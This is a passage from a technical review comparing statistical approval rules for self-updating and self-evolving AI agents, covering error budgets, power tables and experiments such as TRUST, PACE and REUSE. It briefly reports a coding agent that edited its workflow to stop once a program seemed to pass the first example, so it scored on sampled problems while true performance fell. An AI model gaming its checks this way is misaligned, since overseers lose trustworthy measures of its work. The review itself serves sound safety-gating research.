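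Baseline resisted the steady deterioration but failed in the periodic scenario. Its floor was fixed at the first model's performance, so once the software had improved, almost any candidate still passed, and Baseline approved declining models as readily as improving ones. Reset did best in the periodic scenario, with slightly higher sensitivity than BAC and BABR and almost no unsafe approvals, because it tested at a higher level and the declines were large enough for it to detect.

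With accumulating data, Blind, which has no safeguard, had the highest utility. Retraining on more data usually helped, and Blind adopted each gain at once. Its average sensitivity was 0.922, against 0.825 for BAC and BABR, even though it made nearly four unsafe approvals per window. These errors were evidently small, but slight and serious setbacks count equally as bad approvals. The drawback of caution was almost entirely delay, since all the rules that allowed updates finished with a sensitivity of 0.95 or 0.96. A rule that missed a small improvement could approve a larger one later.

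BAC and BABR stayed far below their limits. Neither made an unsafe approval in the 50 runs of the deterioration scenario or the 50 runs of the periodic one. At 95% confidence, this puts the chance of an unsafe approval during a run below about 6% in each scenario. An operator might be able to use a larger budget or a shorter window without many more errors, at least with candidates like these.

The extra budget for benchmarks made little difference. With accumulating data, BABR often found one new benchmark or none within a window, so it gained little extra budget. Feng and colleagues designed another scenario to be less favourable to both BAC and BABR. Every candidate was 0.04 better than the incumbent on both measures, so a rule could not catch up by waiting for a larger improvement. BABR gained extra budget from these faster improvements, but its average sensitivity was only slightly higher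 than BAC's, at 0.757 against 0.753. Reset reached 0.771 and Blind 0.790. According to the study's text, the final models under BABR and Reset differed by 4% on average, but its results table gives both a final sensitivity of 0.802. The case for benchmarks therefore depends more on preventing inflated approvals than on speed, and none of the simulated developers tried to inflate approvals.

### When conditions change

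Even with a window that discards old errors, the tests still depend on the assumption that a comparison on recent data will hold in the near future. Feng and colleagues simulated candidates whose performance rose and fell in cycles. When all the models rose and fell together, keeping their ranking the same, BAC's error rate remained low. When the cycles were out of step, candidates passed while they were ahead and then fell behind. Average specificity under BAC was 0.687, compared with 0.711 for never updating. In that setting, even "unsafe approval" has no stable definition, because an update that looks bad this month may look good the next.

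*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) therefore limits the average loss of the deployed system instead of counting unsafe approvals. The software may decline to make a prediction, which incurs a known loss δ. The method keeps a range of approval strategies, from cautious to optimistic, and gives more weight to those that have recently done well. If conditions change by no more than a set amount at a time, the average loss is at most δ + ε, even if some strategies approve bad updates. A similar guarantee for a policy would need a safe fallback action with a known loss. An insulin program might hand the decision back to the patient, but a vehicle at speed may have no such fallback.

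For software that must run indefinitely, Feng and colleagues doubt that a fully automatic rule can both control errors permanently and approve good updates quickly. They suggest that human experts conduct a comprehensive review every couple of years, with an automatic rule approving updates in between. The time between reviews is then a natural length for the window, and the experts can look for problems the error count misses, such as an unsafe policy that is still in use.

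## Why does a lifetime budget slow improvement?

Under alpha-spending with a 5% budget, the hundredth test runs at a level of 0.0005%. To pass it, a candidate needs much stronger evidence than the first test required, which means a larger improvement or more data. *PACE* (2026) argues that alpha-spending uses up its budget so fast that a self-evolving agent misses real improvements. How far this is true depends on whether later tests can use more data than earlier ones.

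### When each test can use more data

Wu and colleagues give a formula for the data that a simple test needs. Each observation is the candidate's score on a task minus the incumbent's, so it lies between −1 and 1, and μ is the true average difference. After n observations, the test approves the candidate if the observed average is greater than

√(2 ln(1/α_k) / n)

By Hoeffding's inequality, a candidate with no real gain passes with probability at most α_k. The same inequality limits the bad luck of a good candidate, whose observed average falls more than √(2 ln(1/β)/n) below μ with probability at most β. The test therefore has a power of at least 1 − β if μ is greater than the two terms together, which gives

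n = (2/μ²) · (√ln(1/α_k) + √ln(1/β))²

For a true gain of 0.05 and a power of 80%, with the schedule α/(k(k+1)) and α = 5%:

| Test | Level | Paired observations needed |
|---|---|---|
| A single 5% test | 1 in 20 | 7,200 |
| 10th | 1 in 2,200 | 13,100 |
| 100th | 1 in 202,000 | 18,200 |
| 1,000th | 1 in 20 million | 23,100 |
| 1,000,000th | 1 in 20 trillion | 37,000 |

The level falls by a factor of a million from the single 5% test to the thousandth test, but the data requirement only triples because it depends on the logarithm of the level. This logarithmic dependence also appears outside Hoeffding's inequality. Tangri and Calliess prove a lower and an upper bound on the expected number of episodes before a promotion for the betting test in Dejavu, and both bounds grow with ln(1/α_k).

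The data requirement depends more on the size of the gain than on the age of the system. Halving the gain μ quadruples the requirement, a larger increase than alpha-spending causes over a thousand tests. Gains must eventually shrink if the score has a maximum. A score between 0 and 1 has room for at most twenty gains of 0.05.

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, study this effect in agents that rewrite their own prompts, code and tools. If an agent's average score is within u of the maximum, no update can gain more than u. They prove that, in the worst case, the expected number of candidate runs needed to validate an improvement grows at least in proportion to 1/u. So improvement slows as the agent's score nears the maximum, even if every test has a fresh 5% level.

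A noninferiority margin, by contrast, reduces the number of observations a test needs. If the test tolerates a loss of ε, the μ in the formula becomes μ + ε. With ε = 0.05, a true gain of 0.05 needs 1,800 observations at the 5% level. At the thousandth test it needs 5,800, which is still fewer than a single 5% test needs without a margin. However, a margin also allows the policy to get worse gradually.

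### When the data per test are fixed

Some operators can't collect more data for later tests, because patients are few or the candidate has to be judged within a week. Wu and colleagues calculated how power changes in that case. In their example, each observation is +1 or −1, the candidate's true gain is 0.10, and the test must stop after 512 observations. They calculated the power of a betting test with a fixed stake of 0.2 and the highest power any test could have with the same data.

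| Test | Level | Power of the betting test | Highest possible power |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single 5% test | 5% | 28.7% | 73.3% |
| 1st | 2.5% | 23.6% | 62.0% |
| 2nd | 0.83% | 15.1% | 44.8% |
| 10th | 0.045% | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| 40th | 0.003% | 1.0% | 4.0% |

The low power is partly due to the betting test. A stake of 0.2 is slightly too large for a gain of 0.10, so the logarithm of the capital drifts down on average and only a lucky run reaches the threshold. An ordinary binomial test, applied once at the end, would have power close to the values in the last column. But at this sample size, no test can have power above 14.6% at the tenth attempt. To restore 80% power at that attempt, the binomial test would need about 1,700 observations, compared with about 620 at the 5% level.

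The complaint in *PACE* therefore holds for a system with a fixed amount of data per test. If a system can wait two or three times as long for each decision, the budget delays real improvements but doesn't have to prevent them.

### Proofs that improvement must stop

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) makes a stronger claim about a safety gate that accepts an unsafe candidate at step n with probability δ_n and a safe one with probability P_n. Scrivens wants the sum of the δ_n to be finite, so that total risk is limited, and the sum of the P_n to be infinite, so that useful updates never end. The main theorem shows that a gate cannot achieve both if δ_n falls at least as fast as c/n^p for some p greater than 1. Alpha-spending with the schedule α/(k(k+1)) meets this condition with p = 2.

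The proof assumes a fixed overlap between the evidence for safe candidates and the evidence for unsafe ones. Under a further condition on how heavy the tails are, P_n is at most C·δ_n^b, where C is a constant and b is less than 1 but close enough to 1 that p·b is greater than 1. The sum of the P_n is therefore also finite.

A second theorem covers a limited number of steps, N. If the δ_n sum to at most B, the expected number of useful acceptances, even if every candidate is safe, is at most

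N · Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + Δ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and Δ is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average evidence for safe candidates and for unsafe ones. With Δ = 1, a million steps yield at most 87 useful acceptances if B = 1, and about 8 if B = 0.05. A gate that could prove safety for half the candidates would accept 500,000.

The weak point is the assumption that Δ is constant. At a separation of 1, the evidence is so poor that even a single 5% test approves only 26% of safe candidates. If the evidence comes from running the candidate, Δ grows with the square root of the amount of data. About 31 times as much data per test would then raise Δ from 1 to 5.6 and the ceiling from 87 to about 800,000.

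The theorem is more convincing for a gate that judges a candidate from a few features of its parameters, without running it. Scrivens reports separations below 0.1 for such features in three systems. At a separation of 0.1, a gate that approves 5% of unsafe candidates approves only about 6% of safe ones. More data cannot help if the features don't determine whether a policy is safe.

Scrivens also acknowledges an exception to the main theorem. A schedule proportional to 1/(n ln² n) has a finite sum but falls more slowly than the theorem requires, so the useful acceptances may never end. The ceiling for N steps still applies, but it grows without limit, from 9 at a hundred steps to 18 at a thousand and 87 at a million.

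Wu and colleagues prove a narrower result that also covers this schedule. If no possible set of test results is more than C times as likely for the actual candidate as for a candidate with no gain, then a test at level α_k approves the actual candidate with probability at most C·α_k. If the levels sum to at most α, the expected number of approvals over an infinite lifetime is at most C·α, which is finite, so approvals eventually stop. The theorem by Scrivens does not cover the slow schedule because no such C exists for normally distributed evidence, where a sufficiently extreme result can be any number of times as likely for the actual candidate as for one with no gain.

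The proposition limits the number of approvals, but the limit is too large to usefully predict when improvement will stop. With 512 observations of +1 or −1, C is 2^512, and the limit has 153 digits. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the proposition does not show that every system with a lifetime guarantee must stop improving.

### What falls outside the proofs

Both results assume a fixed limit, C, on the strength of the evidence per test, but C rises if the sample grows. The test level falls roughly as 1/k², while C doubles with every extra ±1 observation, so a sample that grows with the logarithm of k is enough to offset the decline. This matches the slow growth in the first table. With such growth, approvals can continue indefinitely, though they aren't certain to.

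The proofs also assume that the test levels have a finite sum, which FWER control doesn't require. Online fallback, for example, keeps the level high during an unbroken run of approvals. But in its simplest version, a refusal at the hundredth test drops the level for the next test back to 0.0005%, however many approvals came before.

Another way out is to share evidence between tests. The proposition concerns fresh evidence for each attempt, but Sun and colleagues designed a method, REUSE, that tests every candidate on one fixed set of tasks. The developer learns only which candidate, if any, passed. As in the medical-software method for reused test data, REUSE divides the budget among all the sequences of decisions that could have occurred. In round t, after p promotions and with K candidates per round, each candidate's share is

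α / [t(t+1) · (p+1)(p+2) · C(t−1, p) · K^(p+1)]

where C(t−1, p) is the number of ways to choose which p earlier rounds had a promotion. In round 200, after three promotions and with eight candidates per round, a 5% budget leaves about 10⁻¹⁷ for each candidate. Yet the smallest gain that REUSE can reliably detect is only 2.4 times as large as in the first round, again because of the logarithm. With 10,000 pass/fail tasks, and candidates that differ from the incumbent on a tenth of them, it rises from 1.2 to 2.8 percentage points. The same tasks serve all 200 rounds.

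A fixed set of tasks eventually becomes too small for any candidate to pass. Even if a candidate wins on all n tasks, the test REUSE uses gives a p-value of 2^(−n), and the significance level eventually falls below that. Sun and colleagues also show that one class of approval rules must require increasingly strong evidence to withstand a developer who adapts to past decisions.

Formal proof avoids the budget because a gate that requires a sound proof never approves an unsafe policy. In Scrivens's construction, suppose a policy is safe with a margin m, and moving its parameters by a distance x changes its behaviour by at most L·x. Every policy within a distance of m/L is then safe, so the gate only has to measure the distance.

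Scrivens tried this on GPT-2, a small language model, with 147,456 adjustable parameters. All 50 sampled policies inside the permitted distance were safe, and the gate would have passed about 35% of proposals. But Scrivens estimated L from samples, so this was not a full proof. For a model with 7 billion parameters, a calculated bound left room for only about two training steps. Such a gate can also keep accepting policies inside the same small region forever without much improvement. To go further, the operator has to prove that a new starting point is safe.

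### Why FDR control can avoid the decline

LORD adds to the error budget after each approval, so its levels need not have a finite sum. Suppose every fifth test ends in an approval, with α = 5% and the weights 1/(j(j+1)) used earlier. The level just before each approval then settles at about 0.29%. The table applies the sample-size formula to these levels, again for a gain of 0.05 and a power of 80%. It also includes the p-value version of e-LORD with the same weights.

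| Test | Alpha-spending | e-LORD | LORD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 13,100 | 12,300 | 12,100 |
| 100th | 18,200 | 14,800 | 10,900 |
| 1,000th | 23,100 | 17,400 | 10,900 |

At the thousandth test, LORD needs a little less than half as much data as alpha-spending. If the amount of data is fixed, the difference in power is much larger. With 512 observations and a gain of 0.10, the best possible test has a power of about 31% at LORD's level and 0.1% at alpha-spending's.

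e-LORD lies between the two because approvals make its later tests cheaper but never enlarge the budget. Even if every test approved its candidate, a constant level would use up budget in amounts proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which have an infinite sum. The level must therefore fall in an endless sequence.

A lifetime budget need not slow improvement when the number of rounds is known. TRUST, the method of Gao and colleagues, adapts e-LORD and by default divides the budget equally among the rounds. Their experiments used a 30% budget and 30 rounds, so the default level is 1% before the first approval and 6% after five. A language model then raises or lowers each round's share according to how promising the candidate looks.

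LORD keeps its advantage only if improvements arrive often enough for approvals to replenish the error budget that testing uses up. Each approval after the first adds 5 percentage points to that budget, which, spread evenly, cover 110 tests at a level of 0.045%. At that level, the best test with 512 observations detects a gain of 0.10 with a probability of 14.6%, so about seven of the 110 candidates must be improvements of that size to produce one more approval on average. If improvements are rarer, the system can continue by testing at a lower level. At 0.003%, the same 5 points cover 1,640 tests, and 25 improvements among them are enough, but approvals are then about fifteen times rarer.

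If improvements stop, LORD's level falls towards zero. In the example with an approval at every fifth test, 200 refusals in a row after the thousandth test would cut the level from 0.29% to 0.004%. That is still far above the level under alpha-spending, and a single approval would raise the next level to 2.5%. But the improvement that ends the run of refusals has to pass at the low level, so the system is strictest when a good candidate is most valuable.

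### When good candidates are the bottleneck

A lenient test doesn't help if no candidate is an improvement. Gao and colleagues prove that, over a fixed number of rounds, the expected share of improving candidates that TRUST approves approaches 100% as the samples grow. The proof assumes a positive margin, a validation pool that grows faster than the samples, and a generator that almost always supplies at least one improvement.

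Cai and colleagues quantify how the generator limits improvement. If each of N independent candidates has a probability P of being good enough, the chance of adopting a good one in that round is at most 1 − (1 − P)^N. With four candidates and P = 2%, this limit is 7.8%, whatever the test level.

One suggested way to find out which stage limits a system's improvement is to test a sample of candidates, including rejected ones, on tasks that neither the generator nor the approval test has used. If few of the candidates are good, the developer should work on the generator. If many are good but few pass, the approval test needs more data or a more efficient design.

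Cai and colleagues applied this to an agent that solves data-science coding problems. Of 288 candidates, only two passed validation on 48 tasks. In the separate check, between 26% and 39% met the target for improvement, depending on how the agent generated them. Those shares are very uncertain, with 90% intervals from 3% to 65%. But further runs confirmed that at least one rejected candidate was a real improvement. Its estimated contribution in validation was 0.146, well above the required 0.05, but there was too little evidence to accept it because the lower confidence bound was only 0.038.

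By contrast, the lifetime budget affected neither of two decisions in an image-classification experiment by Wu and colleagues. The first candidate, trained with a lower learning rate, raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points, and the evidence was strong enough to pass at any significance level a real system could reach. The next candidate won on 401 of 25,000 paired draws and lost on 405, so it would have failed an ordinary 5% test too. On separate images, its gain was 0.04 percentage points, and confirming a gain that small would take more than a million images even at the 5% level.

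A generator can also save budget by screening its candidates on development data, since only those that reach the formal test use up a level, but the screen has to distinguish useful candidates from worthless ones. In the simulated system behind the power calculation, a candidate reached the formal test if the average of four preliminary observations was positive. A candidate with a gain of 0.10 passed this screen 39% of the time, and a worthless one would pass 31% of the time. At the tenth attempt, the screen and the betting test together approved only 1.8% of candidates with a gain of 0.10.

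## What have experiments comparing the approval rules found?

The power calculations predict that FWER control will approve far fewer improvements than FDR control when each test has a fixed amount of data. In Gao and colleagues' experiments on TRUST, two rules that control the FWER approved only three updates in 60 runs, while TRUST, which controls a form of the FDR, achieved the highest average gain of the five rules compared. These results fit the prediction, but the rules also differed in how they defined a bad update and in how efficient their tests were, and those differences explain the gap better than the choice of error rate does.

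### TRUST and four other rules

The agents in this experiment edit themselves, while the language model they run on stays the same. An agent can change its reasoning instructions, its choice of passages to show the model, its memory of past cases and its workflow for checking answers. In each round, a language model suggests three edits, and the one that scores best on 20 examples from the previous round becomes the candidate. The approval rule compares the candidate with the incumbent on up to 40 examples from a pool of 200. Another 300 examples, which no rule uses, measure true performance.

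TRUST limits the *false evolution rate*, which is the FDR with a tolerated loss ε (the noninferiority margin). In the main experiment, ε was 0.10, or 10 points on a 100-point scale, and the limit was 30%. TRUST uses a betting test like Dejavu's, with a default level of 1% that rises after each approval. Every round draws on the same pool, so TRUST requires slightly better results on examples it has used before. The guarantee holds only if this correction is large enough, and Gao and colleagues give no method for choosing its size from data.

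The other four rules were:

- *Greedy* approves any candidate that scores higher than the incumbent on the sampled examples.
- *PACE* runs a betting test at 5% on each candidate, with no lifetime limit.
- *SGM-H* and *SGM-B* are versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine. They control the FWER, using Hoeffding's and Bernstein's inequalities respectively.

Each rule ran for 30 rounds with five random seeds, two models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash) and three benchmarks. HotpotQA contains questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, DROP tests reading comprehension with steps such as counting, and APPS contains programming problems. The table averages the six combinations of model and benchmark. Here an approval counts as an error if it fails to raise the score on the 300 test examples, which is stricter than TRUST's own definition.

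| Rule | Gain (points) | Share of approvals in error | Share of improving candidates approved | Largest drop during a run (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 | 45.6% | 50.6% | 5.0 |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.1% | 8.4% | 0.01 |
| SGM-H | 2.8 | 0% | 0.6% | 0 |
| SGM-B | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.8% | 14.3% | 0.05 |

In one case, an agent that wrote programs changed its workflow to stop once its program seemed to pass the first example in the problem. On the 40 sampled problems, four scores rose, two fell and 34 stayed the same, so Greedy approved the change. But on the 300 test problems, the average share of test cases passed fell from 75% to 67%.

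Greedy still ended with almost the same average gain as TRUST, because it also approved half of the real improvements. If the runs are independent, the difference of 1.2 points has a standard error of about 0.9 and could easily be due to chance. TRUST's lead of 2.4 points over PACE is less likely to be due to chance. With testing, performance hardly ever fell during a run, which is a more certain benefit than any increase in average gain.

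### Why the FWER rules approved almost nothing

The FWER rules had a larger lifetime error budget than TRUST, 50% compared with 30%. They tested the t-th candidate at a level of 12.5%/t, which stayed above TRUST's default level of 1% for the first twelve rounds. TRUST's metric also gave it no advantage before its first approval, because the 1% default is what the Bonferroni correction gives for a 30% budget and 30 tests.

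The rules differed much more in how strong a result they required. Suppose a candidate and the incumbent each attempt the same 40 pass/fail tasks. A win is a task that only the candidate solves, and a loss is one that only the incumbent solves. The table gives the number of wins a candidate needs if it has no losses, calculated from the published settings. The TRUST figure leaves out the correction for reused examples, which can raise the requirement by one win.

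| Rule | Test level | Wins needed out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| TRUST, tolerated loss 0.10 | 1% | 5 |
| TRUST after one approval | 2% | 4 |
| TRUST, no tolerated loss | 1% | 11 |
| PACE | 5% | 8 |
| SGM-H, first test | 12.5% | 13 |
| SGM-H, tenth test | 1.25% | 19 |
| Exact sign test, first SGM-H level | 12.5% | 3 |
| Exact sign test, tenth SGM-H level | 1.25% | 7 |

Hoeffding's inequality is inefficient here because it allows for much more variation than pass/fail comparisons with many ties have. The exact sign test calculates how often a fair coin would produce at least as many wins among the tasks where the two systems differ. With the same metric, budget and definition of an error, the sign test would have required 3 wins at the first test instead of 13. Wu and colleagues used a test of this kind in their own image-classification experiment.

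The margin also matters more than the metric. Removing the tolerated loss raises TRUST's requirement from 5 wins to 11, while the extra budget earned by a first approval lowers it only from 5 to 4. Gao and colleagues varied the margin on HotpotQA with DeepSeek and kept everything else the same:

| Tolerated loss | Gain (points) | Share of approvals in error | Largest drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
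| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.05 | 4.9 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.10 | 11.6 | 10% | 0.02 |
| 0.15 | 11.6 | 57.7% | 5.3 |

With no tolerated loss, TRUST approved nothing in any of its five runs, even though it was controlling the FDR with a 30% budget. The two FWER rules also approved nothing in that setting. With a tolerated loss of 0.15, the share of TRUST's approvals that were errors was nearly as high as Greedy's 64.7%. At that tolerance, two wins out of 40 are enough to pass at the 1% level. Most of these errors may be correct approvals by TRUST's own definition, which counts an approval as an error only if the loss is 15 points or more.

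The budget's size had a smaller effect. With the tolerated loss at 0.10, raising the budget from 10% to 30% increased the gain from 6.8 to 11.6 points, and raising it to 50% brought no further increase. Removing the language model that adjusts the test levels lowered the final score by 1.1 points, which is within the margin of error.

The experiment also provides little evidence about long sequences of updates. Gao and colleagues deliberately gave the agents bad starting instructions, such as answering every HotpotQA question with the first title shown. The averages and standard errors imply that the three SGM-H approvals came in three separate runs, which gained about 27 to 29 points each. TRUST averaged gains of 27.7 and 26.5 points in the same two settings. A single approval could therefore produce almost as large a gain as TRUST achieved in 30 rounds, so the final gain depends mainly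 on whether a rule approves the first large repair.

### A 5% test for each update

PACE's results also suggest that the choice of error metric was not decisive. PACE has no lifetime guarantee, and its error level was five times TRUST's default. If strict levels had been the main obstacle, PACE should have gained more than TRUST, but it gained slightly less. The standard errors imply that only one of PACE's 30 runs contained a bad approval, compared with two for TRUST. PACE requires a real improvement, while TRUST accepts a candidate that is probably not much worse.

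*PACE* reports experiments in which an FDR rule with decaying memory did worse than PACE. Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters revised their own prompts for school mathematics problems. In one version, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, so there was one large improvement to find. PACE found it at every setting tried, with error levels from 1% to 10% and 20 to 80 test problems. The FDR rule missed it entirely at the 1% level. With 20 problems at the default 5% level, the FDR rule's average gain was 41 points, compared with 58 for PACE.

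In a second version, no large improvement was available, and the models' answers varied randomly. Greedy approval made 13 to 21 changes per run, of which 72% to 100% were errors, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. PACE, the FDR rule and an ordinary paired test each averaged less than one approval per run.

*PACE* concludes that a correction across rounds is unnecessary. The evidence is thin, because there were only three to five runs per setting and at most one large improvement to find. With so few approvals, an FDR rule's error budget could barely grow. The experiments do show that FDR control is not always more permissive than testing each update at the 5% level.

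### What a lifetime limit adds to testing

Wu and colleagues isolated the effect of the lifetime limit in simulations where they knew how much each candidate truly gained or lost. They compared testing every update at the 5% level with the Statistical Gödel Machine, which uses the same test but runs the k-th test at a level of 5%/(k(k+1)). Both rules received the same random inputs. About a quarter of the candidates brought a large gain, 20% a gain of 0.05, 30% no change, and the rest a loss of 0.10. Large gains were 0.25 in two of the four settings and 0.10 in the other two. In one setting of each pair, earlier progress also made further large gains more likely.

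In 2,000 runs of 40 rounds per setting, the Statistical Gödel Machine had a family-wise error rate (FWER) of 0.15% to 0.20%, compared with 3.35% to 3.95% for the 5% test. The table covers the two settings in which progress did not affect later candidates.

| Large gain | Rule | Runs with any error | Runs with a harmful approval | Improvements approved per run | Final performance | Observations per run |
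|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5% per test | 3.95% | 0.05% | 5.36 | 1.30 | 5,960 |
| 0.25 | Lifetime limit | 0.15% | 0% | 5.03 | 1.25 | 7,135 |
| 0.10 | 5% per test | 3.95% | 0.05% | 1.30 | 0.121 | 6,524 |
| 0.10 | Lifetime limit | 0.15% | 0% | 0.32 | 0.031 | 6,737 |

The lifetime limit reduced final performance by about 4% when large gains were 0.25, and by about 75% when they were 0.10. It also required more observations in all four settings. It reduced the number of runs with errors, but between 98.7% and 100% of that reduction came from preventing approvals of updates with no effect. Under the 5% test, at most one run in 2,000 contained a harmful approval.

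These updates count as errors only under the strict definition of "unsafe". With even a small margin, they would count as safe, and the two rules would have almost the same error rate. But this result depends on the simulated candidates. Every harmful one lost 0.10, which is easy to detect, while a candidate that lost 0.01 would pass almost as often as one with no effect. A system that produces many slightly harmful updates would gain more from the limit.

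The 5% test also made fewer errors than its level allows. Each run had about 12 candidates with no effect, and about four of them passed the preliminary screen and reached the formal test. The error rate of 3.95% per run is therefore about 1% per formal test of such a candidate. Because the betting test was cautious and the runs were short, there were few errors for a lifetime limit to prevent. There would be more with longer runs or a less cautious test.

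A second simulation compared approval rules with and without a formal test. The system had to choose how finely to divide an interval when computing integrals, and its performance was the share of 36 integrals it solved within a set tolerance. The rule without a formal test approved any candidate that did better on eight sampled integrals. With a tolerance of 0.001, that rule approved a harmful update in 76.5% of runs. Neither the 5% test nor the Statistical Gödel Machine made an error in 2,000 runs.

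Final performance differed much less, at 75.8% for the eight-integral rule and 77.7% for both formal tests. The Statistical Gödel Machine used about nine times as many observations as the simple rule and slightly more than the 5% test. With a tolerance of 0.0001, no rule made an error and all three reached the same performance, so the formal tests used more observations without any benefit. In both simulations, most of the protection against harmful updates came from testing each candidate properly, and the lifetime limit added little.

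### FWER control with more data

The TRUST experiment used 40 examples per test, which is very few for a strict FWER rule. Sun and colleagues used 2,000 or 10,000. In their experiment, a language model improved a program that predicts forest cover from map data, with up to eight candidates in each of 200 rounds. They ran each rule 30 times for each size of test set. Two of the rules used the same paired test for strict improvement and differed only in its level. One tested every candidate at 5%, and the other divided a 5% lifetime budget equally among 1,600 possible tests, or about 0.003% each.

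| Rule | Gain with 2,000 examples (points) | False promotions in 30 runs | Gain with 10,000 examples (points) | False promotions in 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score wins | 7.04 | 75 | 7.19 | 71 |
| 5% per test | 6.45 | 4 | 7.23 | 3 |
| Equal lifetime budget | 2.35 | 0 | 6.90 | 0 |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 0 | 7.19 | 0 |

The lifetime budget reduced the gain by almost two thirds with 2,000 examples and by about 5% with 10,000. This fits the earlier sample-size calculations.

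REUSE also controls the FWER and requires a real improvement, yet it nearly matched the best gain even with 2,000 examples. This is probably due in part to its schedule, which suits a search that makes its largest gains in the first rounds. Each first-round candidate gets about fifty times the budget it would get under the equal split, although some of that budget goes towards a lower bound on total progress.

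### Where the metric makes a large difference

The statistics literature has cleaner comparisons, because researchers can apply several rules to the same simulated p-values. *Online multiple hypothesis testing* compares rules at a limit of 5% over 1,000 independent tests. Real effects averaged three standard errors, so a single test at the 5% level would detect about 83% of them. Alpha-spending detected fewer than 20%, whatever the share of real effects. LORD detected substantially more unless real effects were very rare, and SAFFRON detected more than LORD when real effects made up more than 5% of the tests.

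When more than 70% of candidates were real effects, FDR control with SAFFRON was more permissive than uncorrected testing at the 5% level. It detected more because its significance levels can rise above 5%. When only 1% of candidates were real effects, on average 65% of the discoveries from uncorrected testing were false.

Here the candidates, the data and the definition of an error are the same for every rule, so the difference between alpha-spending and LORD comes from how they set their levels. The difference is large because the sequence is long and each test has a fixed amount of data. Another FWER rule, ADDIS-spending, had clearly higher power than alpha-spending in every setting that Tian and Ramdas simulated with 1,000 tests and an FWER limit of 20%. Its advantage grew with the share of real effects and was also larger when the bad candidates were far below the threshold. However,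 a developer who keeps reusing one test set cannot use ADDIS-spending.

The ranking can reverse in short sequences. *Online error control for platform trials* (2022) simulates medical trials that add new treatments over time and compare them with a shared control group. When only one treatment was effective, all but one of the online rules were more conservative than the Bonferroni correction, which uses the known number of treatments. In the most favourable scenario, every online rule outperformed Bonferroni once there were at least ten treatments. An operator who plans 30 updates and expects two or three to succeed may therefore gain little from FDR control.

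### What a clean comparison would hold fixed

To measure how the metric affects a self-updating system, an experiment should change only the rule that sets the test levels. It should keep the same definition of an unsafe update, including the margin, and the same statistical test, amount of data and correction for data reuse. The TRUST experiment could do this by keeping its betting test and tolerated loss of 0.10 and replacing only its budget rule with alpha-spending. The simulations by Wu and colleagues and the two paired tests in the study by Sun and colleagues nearly meet this standard, but neither study includes an FDR rule. Dejavu's benchmarks can't isolate the metric's effect either, because the methods they compare also train their policies differently.

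Wu and colleagues distinguish two ways to supply the candidates. Giving every rule the same fixed list isolates the rules' decisions. Letting each system continue from its own approved policy is more realistic, because approvals affect later candidates, but the systems then face different candidates and use different amounts of data. They recommend reporting harmful approvals separately from errors of any kind, along with the improvements approved, the improvements missed and the resources used to gather evidence.

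The runs would also have to be long enough for the budgets to diverge. With TRUST's settings, a 30-round experiment starts with the same test level under either metric, and one early repair can account for most of the gain. An experiment with several hundred rounds and moderate improvements throughout would show whether the budget gained from approvals speeds up progress, and how many more harmful updates are approved as a result.

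## What does each guarantee tell the people who live under the policies?

Patients whose insulin doses are set by a self-updating system may want to know the probability that the current policy is unsafe. None of the guarantees gives this probability directly. A test level is the probability that an unsafe candidate passes, not the probability that a policy that passed is unsafe. The FWER and the expected number of unsafe approvals describe the system's whole lifetime. The FDR is an average over all the policies the system approves, most of which any one patient will never encounter.

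### How likely is it that an approved policy is unsafe?

Suppose a share q of the candidates that reach a test are unsafe. Unsafe candidates pass with a probability equal to the level, α_k, and safe ones with a probability equal to the power. The probability that an approved policy is unsafe is then

q·α_k / (q·α_k + (1 − q)·power)

In the earlier power calculation for the betting test used by Wu and colleagues, with a true gain of 0.10 and at most 512 observations, power was 28.7% at the 5% level and 4.6% at the 0.045% level, which is the level of the tenth test under alpha-spending. The table assumes that every unsafe candidate is exactly at the safety threshold and passes as often as the test's level allows.

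| Share of candidates that are unsafe | Approved policy unsafe, 5% level | Approved policy unsafe, 0.045% level |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 15% | 1% |
| 90% | 61% | 8% |

A policy that has passed a 5% test can therefore have a 15% or even a 61% chance of being unsafe. This chance depends heavily on q, which the operator can only estimate. If the generator runs out of good policies to propose, q rises and approved policies are more likely to be unsafe, even though the test level stays the same. A more powerful test lowers the chance. With the same data, the best possible test has a power of 73.3% at the 5% level, which would cut the 15% to 6.4%.

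According to *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008), this probability equals the positive FDR when the cases are random draws. The positive FDR is the average share of approvals that are false, counting only lifetimes with at least one approval. If every candidate is unsafe, it is 100%, however strict the test is.

The paper also distinguishes this average from the probability given a particular test result. If half the candidates are unsafe, a 5% test with 80% power and normally distributed evidence will approve policies of which 5.9% are unsafe on average. But a policy that barely passes, at 1.64 standard errors above the threshold, has a 27% chance of being unsafe, while one at 3 standard errors has a 1.3% chance. A patient can therefore learn more from the strength of the evidence for the current policy than from the guarantee for the whole system.

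### Only one policy is in force

In practice, everyone served on a given day gets the latest approved policy. The FDR would be roughly the answer to the patient's question if the system instead assigned each person at random to one of the policies it had ever approved.

A limit on the FWER also limits the risk on any given day. If the policy in force is an unsafe approval, the lifetime contains at least one unsafe approval, so the chance that a patient is under an unsafe approval is at most the FWER. With a 5% limit, that chance is at most 5% for the first patient and for the ten-thousandth. But this probability applies before anyone knows what the system has approved. Thomas's useless algorithm meets the limit even if every policy it returns is bad. In that case, patients who learn that it has replaced their initial policy can be certain that the new one is unsafe.

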